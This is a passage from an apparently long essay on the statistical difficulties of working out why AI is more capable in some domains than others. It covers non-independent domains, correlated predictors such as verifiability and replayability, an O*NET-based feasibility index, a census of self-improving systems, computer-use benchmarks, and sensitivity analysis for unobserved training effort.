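Dividing domains more finely adds cases and can lower the p-value without adding evidence about verifiability. Suppose the three easy-to-check domains are mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and the three hard-to-check ones are law, architecture and sales. If a researcher splits programming into ten languages, there are 12 easy-to-check cases and three hard-to-check ones, and 455 ways to assign the cases to groups of those sizes. The p-value for the same perfect pattern falls from 0.05 to 0.002, even though the ten languages add nothing new about verifiability because they all use the same kind of automatic test. If the researcher also splits law into ten branches, the p-value falls to about one in 2.7 million.

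MacKinnon and colleagues say researchers should never cluster more finely than the level at which the treatment varies. Clustering too finely generally produces too many false positives, and adding observations to the same clusters makes the problem worse.

The ten languages could still be useful for studying the effect of pre-training exposure. Code in all ten is equally easy to check, but some languages have far more public code than others, so they differ in exposure. The number of independent cases therefore depends on which cause the researcher is studying.

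Domains with different names and kinds of work may still not be independent. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across societies. Societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. *Parasites and politics* explains Galton's point that traits from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. According to *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, two independent traits are also much more likely to correlate strongly if they spread geographically than if they change at random.

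Comparisons of countries have the same weakness. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* notes that researchers usually treat nations as statistically independent data points, although they are not. *Mind the level* cites a study that linked a country's age to its environmental performance. The environmental scores cluster by region, so the study had fewer independent cases than countries.

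Mathematics and programming are not fully independent domains. They share training material, since many textbooks and programs combine the two. Developers train models on both with the same reinforcement learning methods, and often with the same staff. Skills also seem to transfer between them, as Toner's account of models checking their own work suggests. If mathematics and programming count as one case, the six domains become five, with two easy to check and three hard. Five domains can be split into groups of two and three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value rises to 0.10.

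Anthropologists have partly dealt with this problem by choosing cultures that are less closely related. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White used these groups to build a standard sample of 186 cultures. A similar sample of AI domains would take one from each family of related work. It would be much smaller than the usual list of benchmarks, and people would disagree about which domains belong to the same family.

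### Benchmark scores move together

Several studies have measured how closely a model's scores on different benchmarks are related. They use factor analysis or principal component analysis, which summarise many scores with a few underlying ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers models that are now long out of date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) report similar patterns in much newer models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines scores within a single benchmark of language and reasoning puzzles, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of language tasks.

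| Study | Sample | Main pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | One component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and three explain about 97% |
| Kearns | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | One factor explains 72% of the shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Eight factors |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks, 23% of scores available | Two factors predict missing scores best |
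| Zhu | 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks | One component explains 79% of the variance |

Much of this shared movement reflects general progress, but some differences between domains remain. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79, and a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for model size. When Zhu used a model's other scores to predict its scores on benchmarks of professional and agent work, three factors explained 81% of the variance and a single average explained 77%, although the single average did better with some prediction methods.

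The number of factors is a poor guide to the number of domains. It depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors, which is one reason the table includes counts of both one and eight. It also depends on which tests are in the sample. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed near-duplicate benchmarks because their similarity would have exaggerated the shared structure. The factors also don't match the names people give to tasks. Maimon and colleagues found that two sets of factual questions belonged to different factors, while a mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries.

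A more basic reason not to read these results as a count of domains is that they describe differences between models, whereas uneven capability is about differences between domains. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 in mathematics and 30, 32 and 34 in law, one factor perfectly explains how the models differ, but not the 60-point gap between mathematics and law. Zeng and Papailiopoulos remove that gap when they subtract each benchmark's average before measuring how much their factors explain.

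The studies show that testing more models adds little if each new model is better than the last at nearly everything, because its scores mostly repeat the same profile at a higher level. Zhu's 96 configurations also aren't fully independent, since they include only 89 distinct models, some tested at several reasoning settings.

Testing a hundred unrelated models would not increase the number of domains. Suppose each domain has advantages or handicaps that are unrelated to verifiability and affect every model equally, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, which add an independent 5 points of variation per domain. Comparing three easy-to-check domains with three hard-to-check ones then gives a standard error of 5.8 points with one model and 4.1 with a hundred. It would still be 4.1 with unlimited models, because averaging over models cannot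 remove differences between domains that all the models share. More models would help with other questions, such as whether developers differ in their strengths. Epoch AI has found a component of benchmark scores that varies by developer.

### Which domains get a benchmark

The available domains are also not a random sample of human work. People tend to build benchmarks where answers are easy to score and where they expect progress. Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected from public sources are in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and knowledge tests. Only 103 of the 421 configurations in Zhu's wider sample had scores on all three of the less common benchmarks of professional and agent work. METR's comparison across domains had the same limitation.

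Hard-to-check cases are scarce, and a benchmark in a hard-to-check field may cover only the part of the work that is easy to check. In law, for example, it is much easier to test a model with multiple-choice questions about statutes than to test whether it gives a client good advice. Calling a benchmark made of such questions "law" and labelling it hard to check would misdescribe the tasks the model did.

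The choice of which domains to benchmark can even reverse the apparent effect of verifiability. Suppose AI's capability scores in ten hard-to-check domains are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which average 5.5, and its scores in ten easy-to-check domains are the whole numbers from 3 to 12, which average 7.5. If people build benchmarks for all the easy-to-check domains but only for the hard-to-check ones with scores of at least 6, the benchmarked hard-to-check domains average 8. AI then seems half a point stronger in hard-to-check domains, although its average across all ten of them is two points lower than its average in easy-to-check domains.

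The bias can also go the other way, since researchers who want to expose weaknesses may choose the hard-to-check work that AI does worst, which would exaggerate the gap. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that benchmark results influence what developers improve, so building a benchmark may change the capability it measures. It is hard to know which of these effects is larger without a list of untested domains.

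### When task-level data helps

Detailed data on individual tasks is much more useful when verifiability varies within a domain. In programming, an automatic test can show whether a function returns the right number, but not whether the code will be easy to maintain. In law, it is much easier to check that a cited case exists than to judge whether an argument will persuade a court. A researcher can compare easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks within each domain, which removes the effect of any advantage the whole domain shares, such as plentiful data or a large training budget.

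Statisticians often do this with fixed effects, which amount to subtracting each domain's average. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that fixed effects can't be used when the treatment varies only between clusters, because subtracting the averages would remove the treatment too. When the treatment varies within clusters, fixed effects still rarely remove all the dependence between observations, so the researcher should still treat the domain as the cluster. Public code, for instance, may help more with writing a standard function than with designing a large system.

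Suppose models score higher on easy-to-check tasks in all six domains, by 10, 14, 8, 12, 6 and 10 percentage points. The average gap is 10 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, calculated from the six gaps. If verifiability made no difference and each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would be positive once in 2^6 = 64 times, a one-sided p-value of 0.016. Six domains that each contain both kinds of task therefore provide stronger evidence than three domains with only easy-to-check tasks and three with only hard-to-check tasks. This is also why the Ugandan trial's protocol gives six matched pairs as the minimum for a matched design.

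The comparison depends on how well the tasks are matched. Hard-to-check tasks may also be longer or depend more on unwritten context, and the gap would then partly reflect those differences. If skills from practice on checkable code transfer to designing maintainable systems, the model improves at both kinds of task and the gap understates what checking contributed.

A within-domain comparison also leaves out part of verifiability's total effect. If easy checking leads a developer to spend more on training for programming as a whole, the extra training may improve easy- and hard-to-check programming tasks equally, in which case subtracting the domain's average removes that improvement. Measuring it requires comparing domains that differ in verifiability, and there are few of these unless researchers build many artificial ones.

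## Separating predictors that rise and fall together

Suppose researchers had measured verifiability, replayability and capability in a few dozen domains. They would probably try to separate the effects of verifiability and replayability with multiple regression, which estimates how capability changes with one predictor while the other stays the same. In practice, the other rarely stays the same, because programs can often restart the work they can check.

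### What correlation costs

The uncertainty in a regression coefficient depends on how much its predictor varies independently of the others:

variance of the coefficient = σ² / [(n − 1) × s² × (1 − R²)]

For the coefficient of verifiability, n is the number of domains, s² is the variance of verifiability across them, and σ² is the variance in capability that the regression leaves unexplained. R² is the share of the variation in verifiability that the other predictors can predict. Statisticians call 1/(1 − R²) the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the other predictors can predict none of that variation, and it grows without limit as R² approaches 1.

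With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81 and an inflation factor of 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of domains, the researcher needs about 5.3 times as many domains to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors.

| Correlation between the two predictors | Variance inflation factor | Domains needed to match 20 with no correlation |
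| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 205 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1,005 |

Suppose a study covers 20 independent domains and has two predictors, with all quantities in standard deviations and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.7. The standard error of each effect is 0.16 if the predictors are uncorrelated and 0.37 if they correlate at 0.9. A true effect of 0.4 would be 2.5 standard errors from zero in the first case, which is fairly convincing, but only 1.1 in the second. Estimating the effects of the correlated predictors as precisely as in the first case would take about 105 independent domains. Independent domains are scarce, so that many may not exist.

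The same 20 domains give a good estimate of the sum of the two effects. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the sum is 0.16, while the standard error of the difference is 0.72. The researcher could be confident that AI does better in domains that are easy both to check and to replay, but have almost no idea which property is responsible.

Correlation between predictors makes the estimates of their effects less precise without biasing them. Dropping one of the predictors is a common remedy, but it introduces bias. If verifiability and replayability each have an effect of 0.3 and correlate at 0.9, a regression on verifiability alone estimates its effect as 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. The standard error is much smaller, but the coefficient includes most of the effect of replayability. Averaging the two into a single index avoids attributing the effect of one to the other, but their effects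 can then no longer be estimated separately.

### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built such an index for the whole US economy. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a database of what people do in each occupation. The model first decided whether a task needs a physical body. It then rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features that should make reinforcement learning easier:

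- an objective way to verify the result
- a setting that a computer can simulate cheaply
- relevant information in digital form
- little variation from one instance to the next
- few decisions in sequence
- fast and specific feedback
- access through code or text commands instead of a graphical interface
- a finished product that someone can grade.

The RL Feasibility Index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76, and dishwashers score 0.

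The ratings rise and fall together, and one principal component explains 69.0% of their variation. This figure covers only 10,045 of the 17,951 tasks, because the model classified 43.9% of the tasks as physical and gave them no feature ratings. Leaving those tasks out was right for this analysis, because giving them the lowest rating on every feature would have made the features look even more closely related.

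Access through code correlates at only 0.03 with verification, but the other seven features have an average correlation of about 0.75. Verification and simulability, the features closest to verifiability and replayability, correlate at 0.82. This correlation alone gives a variance inflation factor of 3.1, and adding the other features to a regression could only increase it.

Some of this correlation probably comes from how the model rated the tasks. It gave all eight ratings in one response, after writing an overall assessment that included a guess at which feature would score lowest. A task that seemed generally suitable for AI training could have received higher ratings on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The definitions also overlap. The lowest verification rating is for work with "no inspectable artifact", and the rating for a gradeable product measures almost the same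 thing.

If a shared impression (the halo effect) added half as much variance to each rating as the true feature contributes, the true correlation between verification and simulability would be 0.73 rather than 0.82, and the inflation factor would be 2.1. Independent random errors would instead make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If they made up 10% of the variance in each rating, the true correlation would be 0.91 and the inflation factor nearly 6. The published ratings aren't enough to tell which kind of error is larger.

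Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models, and the task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 between models. This supports the eight ratings less than it seems to, because the comparison uses the total index, and two models could give a task similar totals from different ratings. The comparison also includes the physical tasks, which all three models mostly scored as zero.

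A comparison with human ratings has a similar weakness. Human raters in an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, their ratings correlated with the index at 0.85. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks, the correlation fell to −0.10. The human raters were answering a different question, so this doesn't show that the model's ratings are wrong. But the agreement came mostly from recognising physical work, so the ratings of digital work still lack a human check.

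The index also doesn't measure how well AI performs each task. It can suggest how hard it would be to separate the proposed causes, but it can't show which of them matters.

### A census of self-improving systems

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, tried to separate two predictors. Their paper introduces MetaRSI-v1, a system that improves its own training data, software tools and parameters, and surveys 45 systems of this general kind. Each runs a loop in which it examines its own performance, changes something about itself and tries again. The 45 systems account for 55 loops across 22 domains, since some systems work in several domains.

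The census places each domain on a five-step ladder by how people check its practical work. Step 1 is for automatic tests and exact answers, step 2 for simulations, step 3 for reproducing a published result, step 4 for work that needs a laboratory instrument or a robot, and step 5 for expert judgment. Of the 55 loops, 53 are in domains on the first three steps.

Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement happens. Their main evidence is partial correlations across the 17 domains with a usable capability score. A partial correlation measures how two quantities are related after removing the part of each that can be predicted from a third.

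| Predictor of the number of loops | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for the other predictor | 95% interval for the partial correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0.64 | 0.45 (p = 0.08) | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Verifier step | −0.77 | −0.67 (p = 0.005) | −0.88 to −0.26 |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, a standard method that converts a correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. With 17 domains and one control variable, the standard error on the new scale is 1/√13, or 0.28. The partial correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.48, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.03. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.77.

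The census is compatible with capability and verification being equally important, even though only one of the results is significant. The lack of a significant result for capability is not evidence that it has no effect, and its interval includes values larger than 0.67. To claim that verification matters more, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects. In a regression on both predictors, the standardised effects are 0.34 for capability and −0.59 for the verifier step, each with a standard error of 0.18. They differ in size by 0.26, with a standard error of 0.31, which gives a p-value of about 0.42.

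Collinearity is only a small part of the problem. Capability and the verifier step correlate at −0.51, so the variance inflation factor is 1.35. A bigger problem is that the sample has only 17 domains, and they provide less information than 17 unrelated domains would. The six domains on step 1 have 35 of the 39 loops, and no other domain has more than one. The correlations therefore mostly compare a group of related fields, such as software engineering and competitive programming, with everything else.

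Even a much larger census of this kind would not explain why AI is more capable in some domains, because its outcome is the number of loops researchers built, which measures where their effort went. In the causal diagram, the census is evidence for the arrow from verifiability to training effort, and it includes capability as a possible reason for building a loop. Tan and colleagues propose that researchers build loops where checking is easy because those loops take few resources to build. That is plausible, but it would be true even if easy checking did nothing to improve models.

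In the published data, the verifier step's correlation with capability is −0.51, and it shrinks to −0.04 in a regression that controls for the number of published self-improvement projects (loops). This fits the idea that checking improves capability only by attracting effort, but the interval around the second figure, −0.53 to 0.47, still allows for a large direct effect. The number of published projects is also a poor measure of how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends on a domain.

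The capability scores are poor measures too. Five of the 17 are multiple-choice results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and four of those are for step 5 domains (history, health, philosophy and economics). The scores for software engineering and mathematics come from much newer models. Using an old model understates current AI capability in these step 5 domains, while using multiple-choice tests overstates how well AI would do in practical work. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

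### When a control is badly measured

Measuring a control variable badly can make another predictor look important when it has no effect. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a noisy measure of temperature. The false link between ice cream and deaths remained after controlling for these ratings in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs.

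The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects the real quantity, and the heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4. An invented AI example shows the effect of unreliability. Suppose that commercial value correlates at 0.8 with both verifiability and capability, and that verifiability has no effect of its own on capability. Verifiability and capability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Controlling for commercial value reduces this correlation to zero only if commercial value is measured perfectly.

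| Reliability of the commercial value measure | Correlation left between verifiability and capability |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| No control at all | 0.64 |

A reliability of 0.8 is respectable in psychology, but it still leaves a correlation of 0.26 where there should be none. Outsiders' estimates of what each kind of AI work is worth, or of how much text from each domain a model was trained on, could easily be less reliable.

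Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely, because the leftover correlation stays the same size while its standard error shrinks, so a false effect eventually becomes statistically significant. In one scenario that Westfall and Yarkoni examined, with 3,000 cases and a reliability of 0.4, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a false positive 48% of the time. They found the highest error rates at moderate reliability, since very noisy measures rarely produce significant results and very accurate ones allow proper statistical control.

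Noise in the capability scores could change the conclusion of the census. If the scores had a reliability of 0.7 and their errors were random, correcting for the noise would change the partial correlations with the number of loops to 0.58 for capability and −0.59 for the verifier step, and the apparent advantage of verification would disappear. Nobody has estimated how reliable the scores are. The verifier step also has errors, and correcting for those would have the opposite effect. For example, law is on step 5, but its only loop classifies criminal charges, a narrow task with answers that a program can check.

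### Computer use as an unusual case

One domain that breaks the usual pattern can help separate the predictors' effects as much as many domains that follow it. For the 20 invented domains with a correlation of 0.9 between verifiability and replayability, the standard error for the effect of verifiability is 0.37. Adding one domain that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in verifiability but 1 below average in replayability lowers it to 0.24. The same reduction would take more than 25 additional domains that follow the pattern.

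Dwarkesh Patel offered a real example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He was puzzled that AI had improved more slowly at using a computer than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. His explanation is that computer use is hard to replay. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them attempt the same feature, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of popular websites and applications, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour.

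If this is right, verifiability isn't enough on its own, and AI should also struggle to learn to win court cases or run a business. Each attempt can take months or years, and nobody can repeat it with one decision changed. These fields are less useful for separating the two causes, though, because slow results also make the work harder to check.

Computer use differs from programming in more than replayability. Patel himself names two other likely causes. Pre-training includes much less high-quality visual material than text, and video quickly uses up the input a model can handle. One hour of video takes about a million tokens, the small units in which models process text.

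| Kind of work | Easy to check | Easy to replay | Plentiful training data | Compact input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Computer use on live websites | Often | No | No | No |
| Computer use in cloned applications | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An unusual case strongly influences the estimates, so anything else unusual about it does too. Suppose that in the invented example, scarce visual data lowers capability in the added domain by one standard deviation. If the regression didn't include data availability as a predictor, the estimated effect of verifiability would fall by 0.25 and that of replayability would rise by 0.24. Patel's explanation would then gain support from a shortage of data that has nothing to do with replaying.

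The premise that AI improves slowly at computer use is also weaker now. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that AI was far less capable at computer use than at software tasks but was improving at a similar rate in both. The best agent on Yutori's August 2026 leaderboard succeeded 90.2% of the time on the short tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark.

Long tasks remain difficult for models, but they are improving at these too. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent passes. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists partial scores of 49.5% for GPT-5.5, 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra's score covers only the tasks that run offline. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score, 77.9%, but on a version of the benchmark with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

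Agents complete far fewer tasks in full. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 on average. The results also depend heavily on the test conditions. For Claude Opus 5, Steel.dev lists a run by Snorkel AI with 31% full completion, whereas Snorkel AI's own leaderboard shows 44%.

Patel expected rapid progress once AI could build faithful clones of applications by itself. The recent improvement fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it without evidence that developers trained on many more clones. More visual data or better handling of long inputs could also have caused it. Training effort is changing too. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes working with a maker of contract software to turn contracting workflows into training tasks. Such a project could make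 the work easier to replay while also adding data, expert knowledge and money.

Comparing live websites with cloned applications would be more informative, since both involve the same screens and long inputs. OSWorld 2.0 already runs its tasks on virtual machines with self-hosted websites, which shows that developers can make at least some computer use replayable. If models improved much faster on applications with clones than on similar ones without them, replayability would be a more convincing explanation. The choice of applications would still affect the comparison, because developers are likely to clone the ones most valuable to their customers.

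The O*NET ratings could help researchers find other unusual cases that don't involve screens. Ratings of verification and simulability each have a standard deviation of 2.1 points and have a correlation of 0.82, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly 100 of the 10,045 tasks have a verification rating at least three points above their simulability rating. Some of those would be rating mistakes, which are more common among extreme cases, so people would need to check the list before testing AI on the tasks.

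## Allowing for training effort that outsiders cannot see

Unusual domains can help separate verifiability from replayability, but a regression can include only measured predictors. No public dataset records how much training effort developers put into each domain. If developers put more into domains where results are easy to check, a study without effort data will attribute some of the effect of that effort to verifiability.

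### What a full record would contain

For each model, a full record of training effort would have at least five entries per domain:

- Reinforcement-learning compute: how much computing power the developer spent on practice in the domain.
- Tasks and environments: how many problems the model practised on, and in how many simulated settings, such as a copy of an online shop.
- Purchased expert data: the solutions, grading guides and corrections that the developer bought from programmers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists.
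- Staff time: the hours that researchers and engineers spent on the domain, including on repairing faulty graders.
- Pre-training mix: how much of the pre-training text came from the domain, and how often the developer repeated it.

The last entry overlaps with pre-training exposure. The world supplies the text, but the developer decides how much of it to use.

Money is an unreliable common unit for all five because the same sum buys very different amounts of practice. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) compares biology with coding. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) One biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times, with every attempt graded, for a trivial sum. A developer could therefore spend more on biology than on coding and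 still give its model far less practice in biology.

### What is public

The most detailed public account of the market for training tasks is Barber and Denain's January 2026 article in an Epoch AI newsletter. They interviewed 18 people at leading AI developers, smaller AI companies and start-ups that build environments.

Most of the numbers are prices. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and very complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

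The interviewees ranked domains only roughly and did not say how many times more effort coding gets than law. Coding and mathematics tasks were the most common, because developers started with them. Interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in office work such as filing expense reports, and one thought mathematics might be shrinking.

The best-known total is also hard to interpret. As Barber and Denain recount, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The figure comes from discussions at one company and covers all domains together. If the whole sum were spent on tasks at the usual prices, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million.

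The purchase price also leaves out the computing power needed to practise on a task, which the start-up Mechanize puts at about $2,400 per task. A developer that spent $1 million on 5,000 tasks at $200 each would need another $12 million of compute to use them. If it spent the same amount on 500 tasks at $2,000 each, it would need only $1.2 million of compute. Two domains with equal spending on tasks could therefore differ about sixfold in total cost.

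Newer spending figures are larger but hardly more detailed, because they are totals for whole companies or groups of companies. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis staff, puts the leading developers' data budgets for the year at more than $10 billion. It also says that good software-engineering tasks now cost over $10,000 each, a price that was rare in January. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, but gives no separate amount for training environments.

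One of the few figures on training effort in a single domain comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Kourabi and Patel, it trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic took the unusual step of publishing internal data on its pre-training loss over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This loss measures how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so it does not reflect effort in that later stage, which can matter a lot. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Something after pre-training probably made most of the difference, though the test settings also varied.

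Radar Digital adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that limit includes reinforcement learning. The limit applies to each model's total training compute, which the developer could have divided among domains in any way.

### How large the error could be

The error from leaving a factor out of a regression has a simple formula, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, take as their starting point:

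estimated effect = effect at equal effort + γδ

bias = γδ

Here γ (gamma) is how much capability rises with one more unit of effort at equal verifiability, and δ (delta) is how much effort rises with one more unit of verifiability. The bias disappears if either is zero. For a forecaster who wants the total effect of verifiability, γδ overstates the error, because that total includes the capability gained from any effort made because a domain is verifiable.

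In an invented example, researchers rate each domain from 1 to 10 for verifiability, meaning how easy its answers are to check. They find that models score 6 percentage points higher for each extra point of verifiability. But developers also double a domain's training compute for each extra point of verifiability, and each doubling adds 4 percentage points to the score. The researchers' estimate is therefore biased upward by 4 percentage points, and the effect of verifiability at equal effort is only 2 percentage points.

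Other assumptions give very different answers from the same estimate of 6:

| Gain from each doubling of compute (γ) | 0.5 extra doublings per point (δ) | 1 extra doubling per point | 1.5 extra doublings per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percentage points | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 percentage points | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 percentage points | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The public evidence does little to narrow this range, though it does suggest that γ is above zero. EconoTimes describes a guide by Mercor, a company that sells training data, in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of a Qwen model. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. But this is a seller's own result for one model, and comparing some extra training with none doesn't give the gain from a doubling.

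The value of δ is even less certain. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, which suggests that easily checked domains get more effort. But if effort is measured in dollars, δ could be small or even negative, because practice is expensive in fields like biology. The sign of the bias could therefore depend on how the researcher measures effort.

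### The robustness value

Nobody outside the companies knows γ or δ, but a researcher can calculate how strong hidden effort would have to be to explain away the result. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the required strength in one number, the robustness value.

A regression leaves some variation unexplained, both in verifiability and in capability. The robustness value is the share of that leftover variation, the same share on both sides, that hidden effort would have to explain to bring the estimated effect of verifiability to zero. It depends only on the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (the number of domains minus the number of coefficients in the regression):

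f² = t² / degrees of freedom

robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

With 20 domains and verifiability as the only predictor, the regression estimates a slope and an intercept, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom. If the t-value is 3, f² is 9/18 = 0.5, and the robustness value is ½ × (√2.25 − 0.5) = 0.5. Hidden effort could then explain away the whole result if it accounted for half of the variation in verifiability and half of the variation in capability that verifiability leaves unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 with each.

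That would be a strong confounder, but a realistic one for AI, since developers may choose domains largely because they can check the answers. Effort could also have a weaker link to either capability or verifiability if it had a stronger link to the other. For example, if it explained all of the leftover variation in capability, it would need to explain only a third of the variation in verifiability.

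Cinelli and Hazlett also calculate how strong a confounder must be to make the result statistically insignificant, which usually takes much less. The next table gives both values for studies of different sizes, each with one predictor and a t-value of 3:

| Number of domains | To bring the estimate to zero | To make it insignificant at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 75% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 18% |
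| 200 | 19% | 7% |

The first measure misleadingly rates the six-domain study as the most robust. With six domains, a t-value of 3 requires a sample correlation of 0.83 between verifiability and capability, whereas with 200 domains a correlation of 0.21 is enough. The high robustness value reflects that strong correlation, which can easily arise by chance with so few domains. The second measure gives a better warning. In the six-domain study, adding a control that explains nothing would raise the t-value needed for significance from 2.78 to 3.18, and the result would no longer be significant.

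A robustness value also doesn't measure how strong the hidden factor is. To judge that, researchers need knowledge of the subject, which they often apply by comparing the hidden factor with something they have measured. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur, in western Sudan, became more favourable to peace. The attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise had almost no information about whom they would hit, so it is reasonable to argue that, within a village, no hidden factor predicted injury as strongly as gender did.

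For AI, the natural comparison is to ask what would happen if training effort were as closely related to verifiability as commercial value is. But a correlation of 0.5 across 20 domains has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Commercial value could then explain anything from under 1% to 60% of the variation in verifiability, which is too wide a range to show whether a similar hidden factor would fall short of the 50% needed. Outsiders also know much less about how AI developers decide where to put training effort than the Darfur researchers knew about how the attackers chose their targets.

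### Deep and contingent worlds

Public benchmark scores may contain indirect evidence of training effort, because developers that favour different domains should produce models with different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such differences with a principal component analysis of the data behind Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks.

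The first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark contributes to it positively, so it amounts to general capability. In a comparison with component sizes from random data of the same shape, the second component was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise.

Models score high on the second component if they are good at working as agents, for example at operating a computer, but relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. All ten models are now old. The author also estimated many missing scores from the nearest matches in the data. If those matches were often from the same developer, the estimates could have made the developers look more distinct than they are.

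Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce such a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities.

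If each new model gains 5 points in each of ten domains, the cause could be one general improvement or ten separate training programmes that happened to run at the same time. The scores would differ between these two cases if the developer neglected a domain. That domain would still improve if the cause were general, but it would fall behind if each domain's gains depended on its own training programme. To use this test, a researcher needs to know which domains the developer neglected, and outsiders don't have a record of the developer's training effort.

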